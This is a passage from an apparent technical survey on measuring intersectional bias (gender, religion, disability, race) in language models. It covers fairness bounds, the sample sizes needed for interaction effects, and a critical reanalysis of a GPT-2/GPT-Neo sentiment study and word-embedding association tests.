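This guarantee holds even when the averages are misleading. In an example that Foulds and colleagues adapted from a medical study, a university admits gender A at a higher rate than gender B within each of two racial groups (93% against 87%, and 73% against 69%). Overall, it admits gender A at a lower rate, 78% against 83%, because three quarters of gender A's applicants belong to the racial group with lower admission rates. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The value of ε is 1.51 for the intersections, 0.87 for race alone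 and 0.23 for gender alone. Such a reversal can occur in a test on real applications, but not in a prompt test that gives every combination the same number of passages.

The guarantee applies to category averages, not to one-label scores. A model responds to "a woman" as a separate prompt and does not average its responses to "a Hindu woman", "a Muslim woman" and so on, so the score for "a woman" could be higher or lower than all of theirs. These theorems therefore guarantee nothing about intersectional scores when only one-label scores are known, or about one-label scores when only intersectional scores are known.

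### When single-category results are enough

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, ask when results for single categories ("marginal" results) determine the result for intersections. Like Foulds and colleagues, they measure unfairness by the logarithm of the largest ratio between groups. Under two assumptions, the worst unfairness between intersections equals the sum of the unfairness in each category, for the outcome where that sum is largest. The first assumption is that the categories are statistically independent in the population, so that knowing a person's religion does not help predict whether they have a disability. The second is that the categories are also independent among people who receive the same decision.

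In the hiring example, the average selection rate is 30% without a given label and 15% with it, so the ratio is 2 for both blindness and religion. Adding the logarithms of these ratios means multiplying them, which gives 4. This equals the ratio of the 40% selection rate for applicants with neither label to the 10% rate for applicants with both.

When a tester crosses every label with every other, the labels are independent in the population. This doesn't guarantee that they are independent among the selected applicants, and assuming so amounts to assuming the multiplicative rule. Independence holds among the selected applications in the example, where a third mention blindness, a third mention Hinduism and a ninth mention both, but it fails among the rejected ones. With two categories and a yes/no decision, it can hold for both outcomes only if one of the categories has no effect. Molina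 and Loiseau acknowledge that their assumptions are too strong to expect in practice, and they also give a version for a single outcome.

Single-category scores can miss combined bias even when the categories are independent in the population. In Molina and Loiseau's counterexample, two categories divide people into four groups of equal size, with selection rates of 25%, 75%, 75% and 25%. Each category splits people into two halves that are both selected at an average rate of 50%, so measured unfairness is zero for each category, yet two of the four groups are three times as likely to be selected as the other two.

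For the general case, they prove an upper bound that adds an allowance for how far the data depart from independence. The bound covers all but a chosen share of the comparisons between groups. They tested it on a classifier that predicted poverty from nearly 2.5 million American census records, with eight protected attributes at a time. The bounds were loose, but the simple sum of single-category results was reasonably close to the true figure on average. That is encouraging, though a poverty classifier may behave differently from a language model that writes stories about people.

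Molina and Loiseau improved the approximation by measuring some categories jointly where they had enough data. A tester with a limited budget could similarly test all combinations of gender and religion, for instance, and add disability as a separate effect. The tester would still have to judge which categories are likely to interact.

### How much data an interaction needs

Interactions are much harder to measure than the effects of single labels. Suppose a tester divides N passages equally among four prompts: one with neither label, two with one label each, and one with both. The scores of individual passages have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of "blind" is its average effect with and without "Hindu", so it compares one half of the passages with the other half. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

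√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the effect of "blind" when the prompt says "Hindu" minus its effect when the prompt does not. It involves four averages, each from a quarter of the passages:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so measuring an interaction as large as the main effect with the same relative precision takes four times as much data. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, it takes sixteen times as much.

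*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. If the study does detect one, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large, because only exaggerated estimates reach statistical significance. In the table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the number of participants needed quadruples each time the size of the interaction halves, from 664 to 2,656 to 10,624.

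The factor of sixteen depends on the interaction being half the size of the main effect. In a 2023 follow-up under the same title, Gelman gives the example of an effect of 15 points in one group and 25 in the other. If the effect is 10 points in one group and 30 in the other, the factor is four, and if it is 0 and 40, the interaction is as easy to detect as the main effect. Tests of the combinations will therefore easily find extreme patterns such as the gerrymandered classifier but miss moderate interactions.

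The effect of adding "blind" to an otherwise unlabeled prompt is estimated from only half of the data, which makes its standard error larger. The interaction's standard error is only about 1.4 times as large as that, so measuring an interaction of equal size with the same relative precision takes twice the data. This ratio is small because the single-label effect is measured less precisely, and the interaction is no easier to measure than before.

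*most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) disputes the claim, found in some statistics guides, that interactions and main effects are equally easy to detect, calling it a statistical myth that grew out of a correction to the opposite error. The claim is true of regression coefficients of the same size when the analyst codes each label as −1 or +1, but the interaction, as a difference between differences, is then twice as large as the main effect.

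In the hiring example, the main effect of each label is 15 points and the interaction is 10. With 100 decisions per prompt, a tester has about a 96% chance of detecting the main effect at the usual 5% significance level, but only about a 24% chance of detecting the interaction. Raising the chance of detecting the interaction to 80% takes about 510 decisions per prompt. At 100 decisions, an estimated interaction of zero would still be compatible with a true interaction of up to 16 points in either direction. A finding of "no significant interaction" from a test of this size therefore does not show that single-category scores are enough to predict combined bias.

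Adding a third category doubles the standard error again. If the three-way interaction for "a blind Hindu woman" is a quarter the size of a main effect, measuring it with the same relative precision takes 256 times as much data.

A language model can easily generate more passages from the same prompt, but these reduce only the noise from its random choice of words, so a larger test also needs more templates.

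### Testing hundreds of combinations

Testing many intersections will flag some by chance. Of the 280 prompts that Magee and colleagues built, 261 contain at least two labels. If the labels did not interact in any of these prompts, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about 13 as significant. Kearns and colleagues raise the same concern about an earlier method that searches all possible subgroups for unfairness.

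The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here means requiring a p-value below about 0.0002. This prevents most false alarms but makes real interactions even harder to detect. Testers can also name a few combinations in advance, based on theory or complaints from the people concerned. They can also screen all the combinations and then generate new passages for the ones that stand out, an approach that suits language models particularly well. An intersection that scored badly by luck will usually score closer to its predicted value in the second round.

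Partial pooling deals with the noise by using data from other intersections to help estimate each one. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with American census data. Dividing the data by gender leaves 9,216 people in the smallest group. Adding nationality reduces that to 963, and adding race reduces it to 5. Five people are too few to estimate a rate from, but the data on women, foreign nationals and each racial group still provide some information about that group.

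Their model starts with an additive prediction on the log-odds scale and lets each intersection deviate from it as far as the data justify. In a simplified form, the estimate for an intersection is:

estimate = w × observed score + (1 − w) × predicted score

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the observed score and τ is the typical size of true interactions, which the model estimates from all the intersections together. Suppose τ is 5 points and an intersection scores 15 points below its prediction. If s is 10 points, w is 0.2 and the estimated interaction is −3 points. If the tester collects enough data to reduce s to 2.5 points, w rises to 0.8 and the estimate becomes −12 points.

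Foulds and colleagues tested how well several methods could estimate the fairness measure ε for the full census data from 1% of the data. The raw proportions missed ε by 2.1 on average, and the partially pooled model by 0.34. On a smaller set of criminal justice records, the errors were 0.54 and 0.39 respectively. A purely additive Bayesian model had an error of only 0.21 on those records, so allowing for interactions does not always improve the estimate when data are scarce.

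Health researchers use a related method called MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy). They first measure how much average outcomes vary between intersections, then add the single categories to the statistical model and see how much of that variation remains. If 90% of it disappears, the categories' separate effects account for nearly all the differences between intersections, and the remaining 10% reflects interactions. Applied to a language model, this method would directly measure how well additive effects explain the scores of combinations. Because the percentage is an average over all intersections, it can be high even if one group fares very badly.

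Partial pooling has a similar weakness. It assumes that interactions follow a bell curve centered on zero, so it treats a lone extreme score as probable noise and pulls it toward the prediction. If a model rejects only blind Hindu women, a pooled estimate from a small sample will understate the harm. Using more passages for that prompt gives the observed score more weight and reduces the understatement.

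## A worked example with gender, religion and disability in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

The 2021 study by Magee and colleagues is a useful test of the additive prediction because it combines gender, religion and disability, and its appendix gives both the combined and the single-category scores for 19 prompts. The models it tested, GPT-2 (released by OpenAI in 2019) and GPT-Neo (a 2021 open-source version of the design behind GPT-3), are now of historical interest. Both only continue text and lack the later training that teaches chatbots to follow instructions and avoid offensive remarks.

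Magee and colleagues used four sizes of each model, from 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each of the eight models generated 100 passages per prompt, so the average for a prompt such as "A blind Hindu woman" comes from 800 passages. Each passage was about 50 tokens long, and the models used settings for random word choice that are common in story-writing programs.

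A small sentiment classifier based on the DistilBERT model rated each passage from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Most of its ratings are close to 0 or 1, so an average of 0.12 means that it judged roughly one passage in eight to be positive. Magee and colleagues noticed that the classifier rates some neutral sentences as highly negative, so the other seven passages were not necessarily hostile.

### Category averages

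The average over all prompts and models was 0.28. The category averages, which cover every prompt that contains a label, were as follows:

| Gender | Disability | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| person 0.32 | with Down Syndrome 0.34 | Buddhist 0.37 |
| transgender person 0.31 | no label 0.31 | atheist 0.34 |
| woman 0.26 | with OCD 0.30 | Jewish 0.28 |
| man 0.22 | with quadriplegia 0.30 | Christian 0.27 |
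| | who uses a wheelchair 0.29 | Hindu 0.25 |
| | autistic 0.28 | no label 0.23 |
| | blind 0.27 | Muslim 0.21 |
| | with schizophrenia 0.26 | |
| | deaf 0.25 | |
| | disabled 0.22 | |

Prompts that did not mention religion averaged 0.23, lower than those with any religious label except "Muslim". These averages contradict Magee and colleagues' own claim, in their discussion, that leaving religion out is preferable to any explicit label. A missing label is therefore a poor baseline for religion. "Hindu" looks slightly favorable against it but unfavorable against the overall average.

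For disability, every label except "with Down Syndrome" scored below the null label. The two physical disabilities, quadriplegia and wheelchair use, had higher average scores than blindness and deafness, so the averages do not support the claim in Robertson and colleagues' later summary of the experiment that physical disabilities had especially low scores.

These averages can differ a lot from one-label scores. "With quadriplegia" has one of the higher category averages for disability, but "A person with quadriplegia" was among the lowest-scoring fifth of prompts in seven of the eight models. No other prompt about quadriplegia was in that group as often. In the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, "a person" scored 0.50, while all prompts with the word "person" averaged 0.37. The study does not list all one-label scores, so it can show how well category averages predict scores for intersections,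 but not how well an ordinary single-category test would.

### The 19 low-scoring intersections

Magee and colleagues compared each three-label prompt with the averages for its three labels. They report that 19 prompts scored significantly below all three averages, and that only "An Atheist person with Down Syndrome" and "An Atheist transgender person with Down Syndrome" scored above all three. When they also compared the prompts with pairs of labels, only "A blind Hindu woman" and "A deaf Hindu woman" scored below every single label and every pair. They take these two prompts as evidence that some intersectional bias cannot be deduced from single categories.

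They give the 19 prompts as 8.8% of 252, but 19 is 7.5% of 252. It is 8.8% of 216, the number of prompts that combine one of six religious labels (including "atheist"), one of nine disability labels and one of four gender terms. In this count "person" is a gender label, so "A blind Muslim person" is a three-label prompt.

Two of the 19 do not meet the stated condition. "A blind Muslim person" and "A blind Muslim transgender person" both scored 0.22, slightly above the 0.21 for "Muslim". The test may instead have compared each prompt with the average of its three categories, and both prompts fall below that average.

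The comparison with pairs may also be incomplete. Magee and colleagues report that five pairs, or 8.3%, scored below their single labels: "A Hindu man", "A Muslim man", "A Muslim woman", "A disabled man" and "An autistic woman". That percentage implies 60 pairs, the number that combine a gender term with either a religion or a disability. The count leaves out pairs of a religion and a disability, presumably because "a blind Hindu" needs a noun after it. If the test of three-label prompts left them out too, "A blind Hindu woman" scored below "A Hindu woman" and "A blind woman" but was not compared with a pair of "blind" and "Hindu", so that combination could still explain its low score.

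### Applying the additive prediction

The worst-category rule that Magee and colleagues used can flag an intersection even when the effects of its labels are only additive. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, applies the additive prediction to their published averages to estimate how much of the reported effect is additive.

For "A disabled Muslim man", the three labels are 0.06, 0.07 and 0.06 below the overall average:

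0.28 − 0.06 − 0.07 − 0.06 = 0.09

The observed score was 0.10, so simple addition predicts it almost exactly. For "A blind Hindu woman", the three labels are only slightly below average:

0.28 − 0.01 − 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.22

The observed score was 0.16, which is 0.06 lower than predicted. In their appendix, Magee and colleagues instead compare each score with the mean of its three category averages. By that measure, the gap is 0.12 for "A disabled Muslim man" and 0.10 for "A blind Hindu woman", so the prompt with no apparent interaction looks more extreme.

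| Prompt | Mean of single categories | Additive prediction | Observed | Observed minus additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disabled Muslim man | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.10 | +0.01 |
| A blind Muslim man | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| An autistic Muslim man | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| A deaf Hindu man | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| A disabled Muslim woman | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.15 | +0.02 |
| A deaf Hindu woman | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
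| A blind Hindu woman | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| A deaf Christian woman | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| A blind Muslim person | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | −0.02 |

Across all 19 prompts, the average gap is about 0.09 when measured against the mean of the single categories, but only about 0.02 against the additive prediction. Adding the effects of the separate labels therefore accounts for nearly four fifths of the apparent intersectional effect. The mean is a weak baseline because, with three labels, it predicts only a third of the effect that addition predicts.

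Adding the single-category effects, without any interaction, would also make 48 of the 216 three-label prompts score below each of their single categories, based on the rounded averages. Many of them would do so by too little to be statistically significant. These 48 include all 17 of the listed prompts that actually scored below each single category.

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) later found the same problem on a larger scale. The study used language models' answers to questionnaires about imaginary Indian people to build 150 artificial datasets, each with 738 pairs of labels and no interactions between labels. A common test, which checks whether a pair deviates more than either label alone, wrongly flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset. The study's own test, which compares each pair with an additive prediction, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09.

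### How reliable the recalculation is

Magee and colleagues rounded their figures to two decimals. The rounding errors in one comparison add up to at most 0.03, which could explain most of the gaps in the table but not the gap of 0.06 for "A blind Hindu woman".

Chance probably doesn't explain that gap either. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.16 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.37, so the standard error for 800 passages is at most 0.013. A gap of 0.06 is more than four times that. But if rounding accounted for half of the gap, the rest would be only about two standard errors, and several of the 216 prompts would deviate that far by chance.

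The 19 prompts are also a biased sample, because the paper selected them for their low scores. When every label is crossed with every other, interactions calculated from category averages must average zero over all 280 prompts. A group chosen for its low scores will therefore usually fall somewhat below the additive prediction, so an average gap of 0.02 is weak evidence of anything beyond this selection effect.

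The scale also has a floor. A prompt with a predicted score of 0.09 can score at most 0.09 below it, which makes extra harm hard to detect for the people whom the model already portrays most negatively. All three listed prompts with both "disabled" and "Muslim" scored at or above their predictions, as expected near a floor. The multiplicative rule predicts 0.13 instead of 0.09 for "A disabled Muslim man", which turns its small positive gap into a gap of −0.03. Under this rule, the average gap for the 19 prompts is about 0.03 instead of 0.02. "A blind Hindu woman" scores 0.06 below its prediction under either rule, so the choice of scale does not explain that gap.

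The most likely candidate for a real interaction is therefore a blind or deaf Hindu woman. Magee and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a different reason. "A deaf Hindu man" also scored 0.04 below its prediction, which suggests that the interaction may be between "Hindu" and a sensory disability, with "woman" adding little. Scores for "A blind Hindu man" and "A blind Hindu person" would help settle this, but neither prompt is on the published list.

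### What the passages were about

"A blind Muslim man" scored 0.12, close to its additive prediction of 0.14, which suggests that the labels simply combine, but the text of the passages gives a different impression. Magee and colleagues sorted the vocabulary of the passages into five topics using a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together. All five topics were about violence and crime, with words such as "killed", "attacked", "police", "arrested" and "mosque", and none of the most probable words referred to blindness.

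The passages may still have mentioned blindness. Magee and colleagues removed all words of four letters or fewer before building the topics, which would include "eyes" and "cane", and they list only the ten most probable words for each topic. But longer words such as "vision" or "sight" would have stayed in, and religion clearly dominated the content. A tester with only the sentiment score might have tried to correct the model's view of blindness, which apparently had little to do with the problem.

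The topics for "A Buddhist person with Down Syndrome", the highest-scoring prompt, included words about religion, such as "meditation", "belief" and "teaching", and about disability, such as "syndrome", "diagnosed" and "condition". So the stories can reflect a disability label even when the prompt also has a religious one. Magee and colleagues published topics for only three prompts, and "A Muslim man" was not among them, so readers can't tell whether adding "blind" to that prompt changed the stories at all.

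Neither the sentiment score nor the list of words shows who did what to whom. In one sample passage, a deaf Muslim person is assaulted in Melbourne and sues the city for failing to intervene. A classifier might rate this as negatively as a story in which the same person commits the assault, although only the second portrays the person as violent. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem with toxicity scores in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*. In one of their examples, the classifier marked a passage as highly toxic because it described a sexual assault on a bride, the subject of the prompt.

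### Prompt length and story openings

Longer prompts scored higher, and the effect was large enough to matter for gender. In a regression that also accounted for which categories a prompt mentioned, the predicted score was 0.14 higher for the longest prompt than for the shortest, which is more than the difference between any two gender labels. "Transgender person" is 15 characters longer than "man", and at that rate the extra length would add almost 0.05 to the score, about half of the gap between them. Length explains almost none of the differences between religion labels. "Buddhist" is only two characters longer than "Muslim", which would account for less than 0.01 of the 0.16 gap between them.

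The regression explained only 7% of the variation between passages, so length is a poor guide to any single passage. Length can still matter for averages, because most of the remaining variation is random and largely cancels out over hundreds of passages.

The opening "Once upon a time" had a larger effect than length. In the smallest GPT-2 model, it moved "man" from last place to first, with an average of 0.43, compared with 0.40 for "woman" and 0.39 for "transgender person". It also changed which disabilities scored lowest. "With schizophrenia" and "who uses a wheelchair" were now at the bottom with 0.34, and "blind" and "deaf" no longer had low scores. "Muslim" remained the lowest religious label at 0.33 and "Buddhist" the highest at 0.50, with all the others between 0.40 and 0.42.

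Other openings, such as "In today's news" and "Thankfully", mostly left the original order unchanged, so the change probably came from the fairy-tale setting rather than the extra words. Magee and colleagues suggest that "man" and "woman" on their own lead the model toward news reports, where men often appear in stories about crime, while a fairy tale gives men other roles.

This limits any prediction from single categories. In the smallest GPT-2 model, without the opening, the additive formula predicts 0.10 for a Muslim man with schizophrenia and 0.13 for a Muslim woman with schizophrenia. With the opening, it predicts 0.28 for the man and 0.25 for the woman. The formula might be accurate in both cases, but a tester who had measured the single labels in only one setting would rank the man and the woman in the wrong order in the other.

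In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded the templates of earlier bias tests without changing their meaning. The resulting changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% decrease to a 162% increase, depending on the task.

### The scorer's own bias

Some of the differences between labels may come from the classifier that scores the passages. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, gives the example of a sentence that says only that a film was shot in a certain country. The classifier's probability that the sentence is positive is 0.89 if the country is France and 0.08 if it is Afghanistan. A passage about a Muslim could therefore score badly just because it mentions Afghanistan.

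Disability terms have a similar effect. In *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) inserted different words into sentences such as "I have a ___ friend". Everyday disability terms such as "deaf" and "blind" lowered the score from a DistilBERT sentiment tool by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.05 for ordinary adjectives such as "new" and "big". In the GPT study, the average for the "disabled" category is only 0.09 below the average for no disability label. The two tests may not use the same scale, but the scorer could plausibly account for a substantial part of that 0.09 gap.

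Magee and colleagues were aware of the risk and scored the passages both with and without the prompt. Their tables do not indicate which scores they show. Removing the prompt would only partly help, because a passage about a blind woman will often mention blindness again.

The direction of a small difference can depend on the scorer. When Akyürek and colleagues compared GPT-2's passages about women and men, one sentiment tool rated those about women 3% higher and a version of DistilBERT rated them 6% lower. The difference of 0.04 between "man" and "woman" in the GPT study is therefore weak evidence, especially since it also reversed with a different opening.

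### Model size and training data

Magee and colleagues expected larger models and more varied training data to reduce bias. Both raised the average score, but a higher average does not mean smaller differences between groups. Models with fewer than 500 million parameters averaged 0.27 and larger ones 0.29, while GPT-2 averaged 0.26 and GPT-Neo 0.30.

In the larger models, "man", "transgender person", "Buddhist" and "with Down Syndrome" were further from the null label of their category than in the smaller ones. The differences for "Muslim" and "disabled" did not change significantly. "A blind Hindu woman" and "A deaf Hindu woman" scored lower in larger models, both in absolute terms and relative to other prompts, so if they reflect a real interaction, it got worse as models grew.

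GPT-Neo's training data, the Pile, is about 20 times as large as GPT-2's and was deliberately drawn from a wide range of sources. The gaps for "man", "Buddhist" and "with Down Syndrome" were smaller in GPT-Neo than in GPT-2, but the gap for "Muslim" was larger. In the largest GPT-2 model, "Muslim" scored 0.19, just below the 0.20 for no religious label. In the largest GPT-Neo model, "Muslim" scored 0.25 and no label scored 0.28. "Transgender person" scored above "person" in three of the four GPT-2 models but below it in all four GPT-Neo models, and prompts with that label fell by an average of 49 places in the ranking of all 280 prompts.

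Checks on training data may not reveal such differences in advance. *The Pile* (2021), which describes the dataset, reports no significant difference in sentiment between words near male pronouns and words near female pronouns. Yet "man" scored 0.06 lower than "woman" in the largest GPT-Neo model. The Pile's texts do associate men more with words such as "military" and "criminal", which is consistent with the idea that "A man" leads a model toward crime reports.

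The mixed result for size agrees with later research. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) tested three newer model families on BBQ, the question-answering test, and found that accuracy increased with size in every family but bias followed no simple trend. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that the correlation between model size and measured religious bias on one benchmark was 0.73 when the test compared groups directly, but only 0.23 when it presented each group separately. Magee and colleagues presented each description separately, so their design might have missed an increase in bias that a direct comparison would show.

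### Which conclusions hold up

The finding about Muslims is the strongest. "Muslim" had the lowest average of the religious labels, the gap is too large for prompt length to explain, and it persisted in a fairy-tale setting. Researchers have also found the association between Muslims and violence in later systems. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) reports that it was weak in InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to avoid such output, but that violent passages became several times more common when prompts used typical Muslim names. In ChatGPT the bias was many times stronger, with or without names. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites studies from as late as 2025 with similar results.

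The ranking of the gender labels does not hold for these models in general, and Magee and colleagues call gender bias minor and dependent on context. Their evidence on disability is somewhat stronger. Disability labels lowered scores with and without the fairy-tale opening, but the order of the labels changed, and the scorer probably exaggerated the effect.

Magee and colleagues draw two conclusions about intersectional bias that are hard to reconcile. They write that one can largely infer it from the single categories, but also that the results point to a "multiplying effect" of combining them. The recalculation supports the first conclusion but gives little support to the second, since adding the separate effects predicts most of the low scores quite well.

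Their claim that some combinations are unpredictable now depends mainly on "A blind Hindu woman" and, less clearly, "A deaf Hindu woman". Two examples are limited evidence, but later studies of other categories also find that interactions exist but are uncommon. In 13 open models, Rahul and colleagues found interactions in 3.0% of label pairs on average, compared with 7.1% for the test that ignores additive effects. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes interactions as "real but sparse and model-specific" and reports none in two of the models tested.

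Some estimates of unpredictable bias are higher. In *HInter* (2025), a test that changes identity words in a text and checks whether the model's answer changes, 16.6% of the intersectional errors did not appear when only one identity was changed. But such errors can occur without any interaction in the model's underlying scores. Suppose an applicant needs 50 points to pass and starts with 60, and each of two labels lowers the score by 6. With either label alone the applicant passes with 54, but with both the applicant fails with 48. A tester who saw only the decisions would find no bias for either label alone, although the combined effect on the score is exactly the sum of the two separate effects.

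## Tests on word associations and generated text

Researchers first tested for bias in the vectors that models use to represent words, and later in the text that models generate. Most of the early tests combined race with gender. Researchers added religion and disability mainly in the tests on generated text.

### Association tests for race and gender

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017, adapts a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts. The tester picks two equally long lists of names, such as common names of white and Black Americans, and two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Each name gets the vector association score defined earlier, here called s. The effect size d then compares the two groups:

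d = (mean s of the first group − mean s of the second group) / standard deviation of s over all the names

To judge significance, the tester shuffles the names between the groups and counts how often a shuffle produces a larger difference than the real grouping. The effect size cannot exceed 2, because the standard deviation over all the names is at least half the difference between the two means.

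WEAT needs one fixed vector per word, but in newer models a word's vector changes with the sentence around it. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) therefore introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which places each word in a bland sentence such as "This is a doctor" and compares the vectors of whole sentences. SEAT detected less bias than WEAT had in older word vectors. But the bland sentences may not be neutral, so a weak result does not prove that a model is unbiased.

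The paper also tested for the stereotype of the angry Black woman by comparing how strongly Black women's names and white women's names were associated with adjectives from discussions of the stereotype. Both lists contain only women, so the test can show a racial difference among women, but showing that the stereotype is specific to Black women would also require a list of Black men's names.

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, compared all four combinations of race and gender in seven models. The table shows effect sizes for pleasantness in two of those models, based on the vectors of names outside any sentence. A positive number means the first group's names are closer to pleasant words.

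| Comparison | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (smallest) |
|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 0.37 | 1.43 |
| White men and white women | −0.42 | 1.06 |
| White men and Black women | 1.19 | 1.64 |
| White women and Black women | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| Black men and Black women | 0.96 | 0.70 |

Tan and Celis conclude that Black women suffer more from bias than people who are Black or female but not both. In almost every case where the difference between white men and Black women was significant, it was larger than the corresponding difference for race or gender alone. But separate race and gender effects would produce the same pattern if they were added together. Tan and Celis acknowledge that their work is only a preliminary look at how the categories interact.

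Their BERT results look like an interaction. The race difference among men and the gender difference among white people add up to −0.05, which would predict almost no bias against Black women, but the observed effect is 1.19. However, effect sizes do not add exactly, because each comparison has its own standard deviation, and one of the two differences (−0.42) was not statistically significant. The pattern also mostly disappears when the same names appear in sentences. In that test, the race and gender differences are 0.85 and −0.59, which add up to 0.26, and the observed effect for Black women is 0.42.

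For GPT-2, the same sum is 2.49, above the maximum of 2, so the observed 1.64 is not evidence that bias against Black women is less than additive. A test for an interaction should use the differences in s before division by the standard deviation.

The choice of vector also affects whether a test finds bias. Tan and Celis found 93 cases in which a model showed a significant effect in the vector for the name, the vector for the sentence, or both. The effect appeared in both vectors in only 35 of these cases.

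Another problem with single-category tests on vectors is that their labels may not be neutral about a second category. *Unequal Representations* (2020) found that both BERT and an older set of word vectors represent women as implicitly white and Black people as implicitly male. This matches the theory of intersectional invisibility and means that the result of testing "woman" against "man" may not apply to Black women.

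### Searching for emergent stereotypes

WEAT can only measure associations the tester has thought of in advance. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, instead searched for the words that a set of vectors links to an intersectional group. They used GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text.

The first method, Intersectional Bias Detection, represents each group by typical names, such as Aisha, Keisha and Latoya for African American women, and looks for words strongly associated with one group's names. The second, Emergent Intersectional Bias Detection, then discards words that the vectors also associate with one of the component groups. For example, people stereotypically associate "hair weaves" with African American women but not with African Americans or women in general, so the term should remain.

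Guo and Caliskan checked the results against the attributes that students had listed in Ghavami and Peplau's study. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) reprints several of these lists. "Loud" and "athletic" appear for both African American women and men, while "confident" and "unfeminine" appear only for the women.

| Group | Type of stereotype | Accuracy | Chance of a correct random pick |
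|---|---|---|---|
| African American women | any | 81.6% | 14.3% |
| African American women | emergent | 84.7% | 9.2% |
| Mexican American women | any | 82.7% | 13.3% |
| Mexican American women | emergent | 65.3% | 6.1% |

These results are well above chance, but a method that rejected every word would probably score higher. All eight percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 98, which suggests that Guo and Caliskan tested 98 words and counted correct rejections as successes. In that case, 14 of the words were stereotypes of African American women, and rejecting every word would be correct for the other 84, or 85.7%, compared with the reported 81.6%. Rejecting every word would also beat the reported accuracies in the other three rows. The accuracies therefore do not show how many of the stereotypes the methods found. The share of stereotypes found and the share of false alarms would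 be more informative.

Guo and Caliskan also measured bias in models whose vectors depend on context. For each test, they drew up to 10,000 sentences from Reddit comments, calculated many effect sizes and averaged them. The size of the bias varied greatly with the sentence. Bias was largest for groups such as African American women, but as with Tan and Celis's result, this could be the sum of the separate effects of race and gender.

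*WordBias* (2021), an interactive tool for exploring word vectors, brought religion into this line of work, with "Black Muslim Males" as an example of an intersectional group. The tool scores words separately for each category, so a user can find words that lean toward Black, Muslim and male at once. It is poorly suited to finding emergent stereotypes, because a word linked only to the combination would not stand out on any of the three scores.

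### Religion and gender in GPT-2's occupations

In *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021), Kirk, Jun and colleagues applied a proper test for interactions to generated text. They had the smallest GPT-2 model complete sentences such as "The Muslim woman works as a" and used software to extract the job titles. The prompts combined gender with religion, ethnicity, sexuality, political affiliation or the continent a name comes from. The researchers collected 396,000 completions, including 7,000 for each combination of gender and religion.

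For each common job, they fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of the job = β₀ + β₁ × woman + γ × religion + δ × (woman and religion)

"Woman" is 1 if the prompt says "woman" and 0 if it says "man", and each religion has its own γ and δ. β₀ is the log-odds for a man with no stated religion. If δ is zero, replacing "man" with "woman" changes the odds by the same factor whether or not the prompt mentions that religion. A nonzero δ is an interaction on the log-odds scale.

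| Term | Share of 64 jobs with a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Woman | 61% |
| Woman and Jewish | 33% |
| Woman and Christian | 27% |
| Woman and Hindu | 27% |
| Woman and Muslim | 25% |
| Woman and Buddhist | 19% |

At the 5% level, chance alone would produce significant interactions for about three jobs per religion. The actual numbers are between about 12 and 21, so real interactions exist, but they are small on average. Adding gender to the regression raised a standard measure of fit (pseudo-R²) by 3.31 percentage points, and adding the interactions raised it by only another 0.39. The other categories gave similar results, with interactions adding between 0.40 and 0.46 points.

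The comparison probably exaggerates the role of gender, since Kirk and colleagues did not merge pairs such as "waiter" and "waitress". GPT-2 could assign men and women the same jobs and still show a large gender effect for both words. Vocabulary also partly explains some of the interactions, because "nun" and "monk" depend on religion and gender by definition. Religious occupations differed strongly by gender, with "nun" especially common for Buddhist women, "rabbi" for Jewish men and "monk" for Buddhist men.

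Associations that follow from the definitions of words can still be harmful. GPT-2 generated the job "monk" for 4% of Buddhist men. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for this share to be accurate in the United States, each of the country's roughly 1,000 Buddhist centers would need more than 70 monks. The typical jobs for Hindu men and women were not religious and included bouncer and massage therapist, which do not follow from the definitions of the words.

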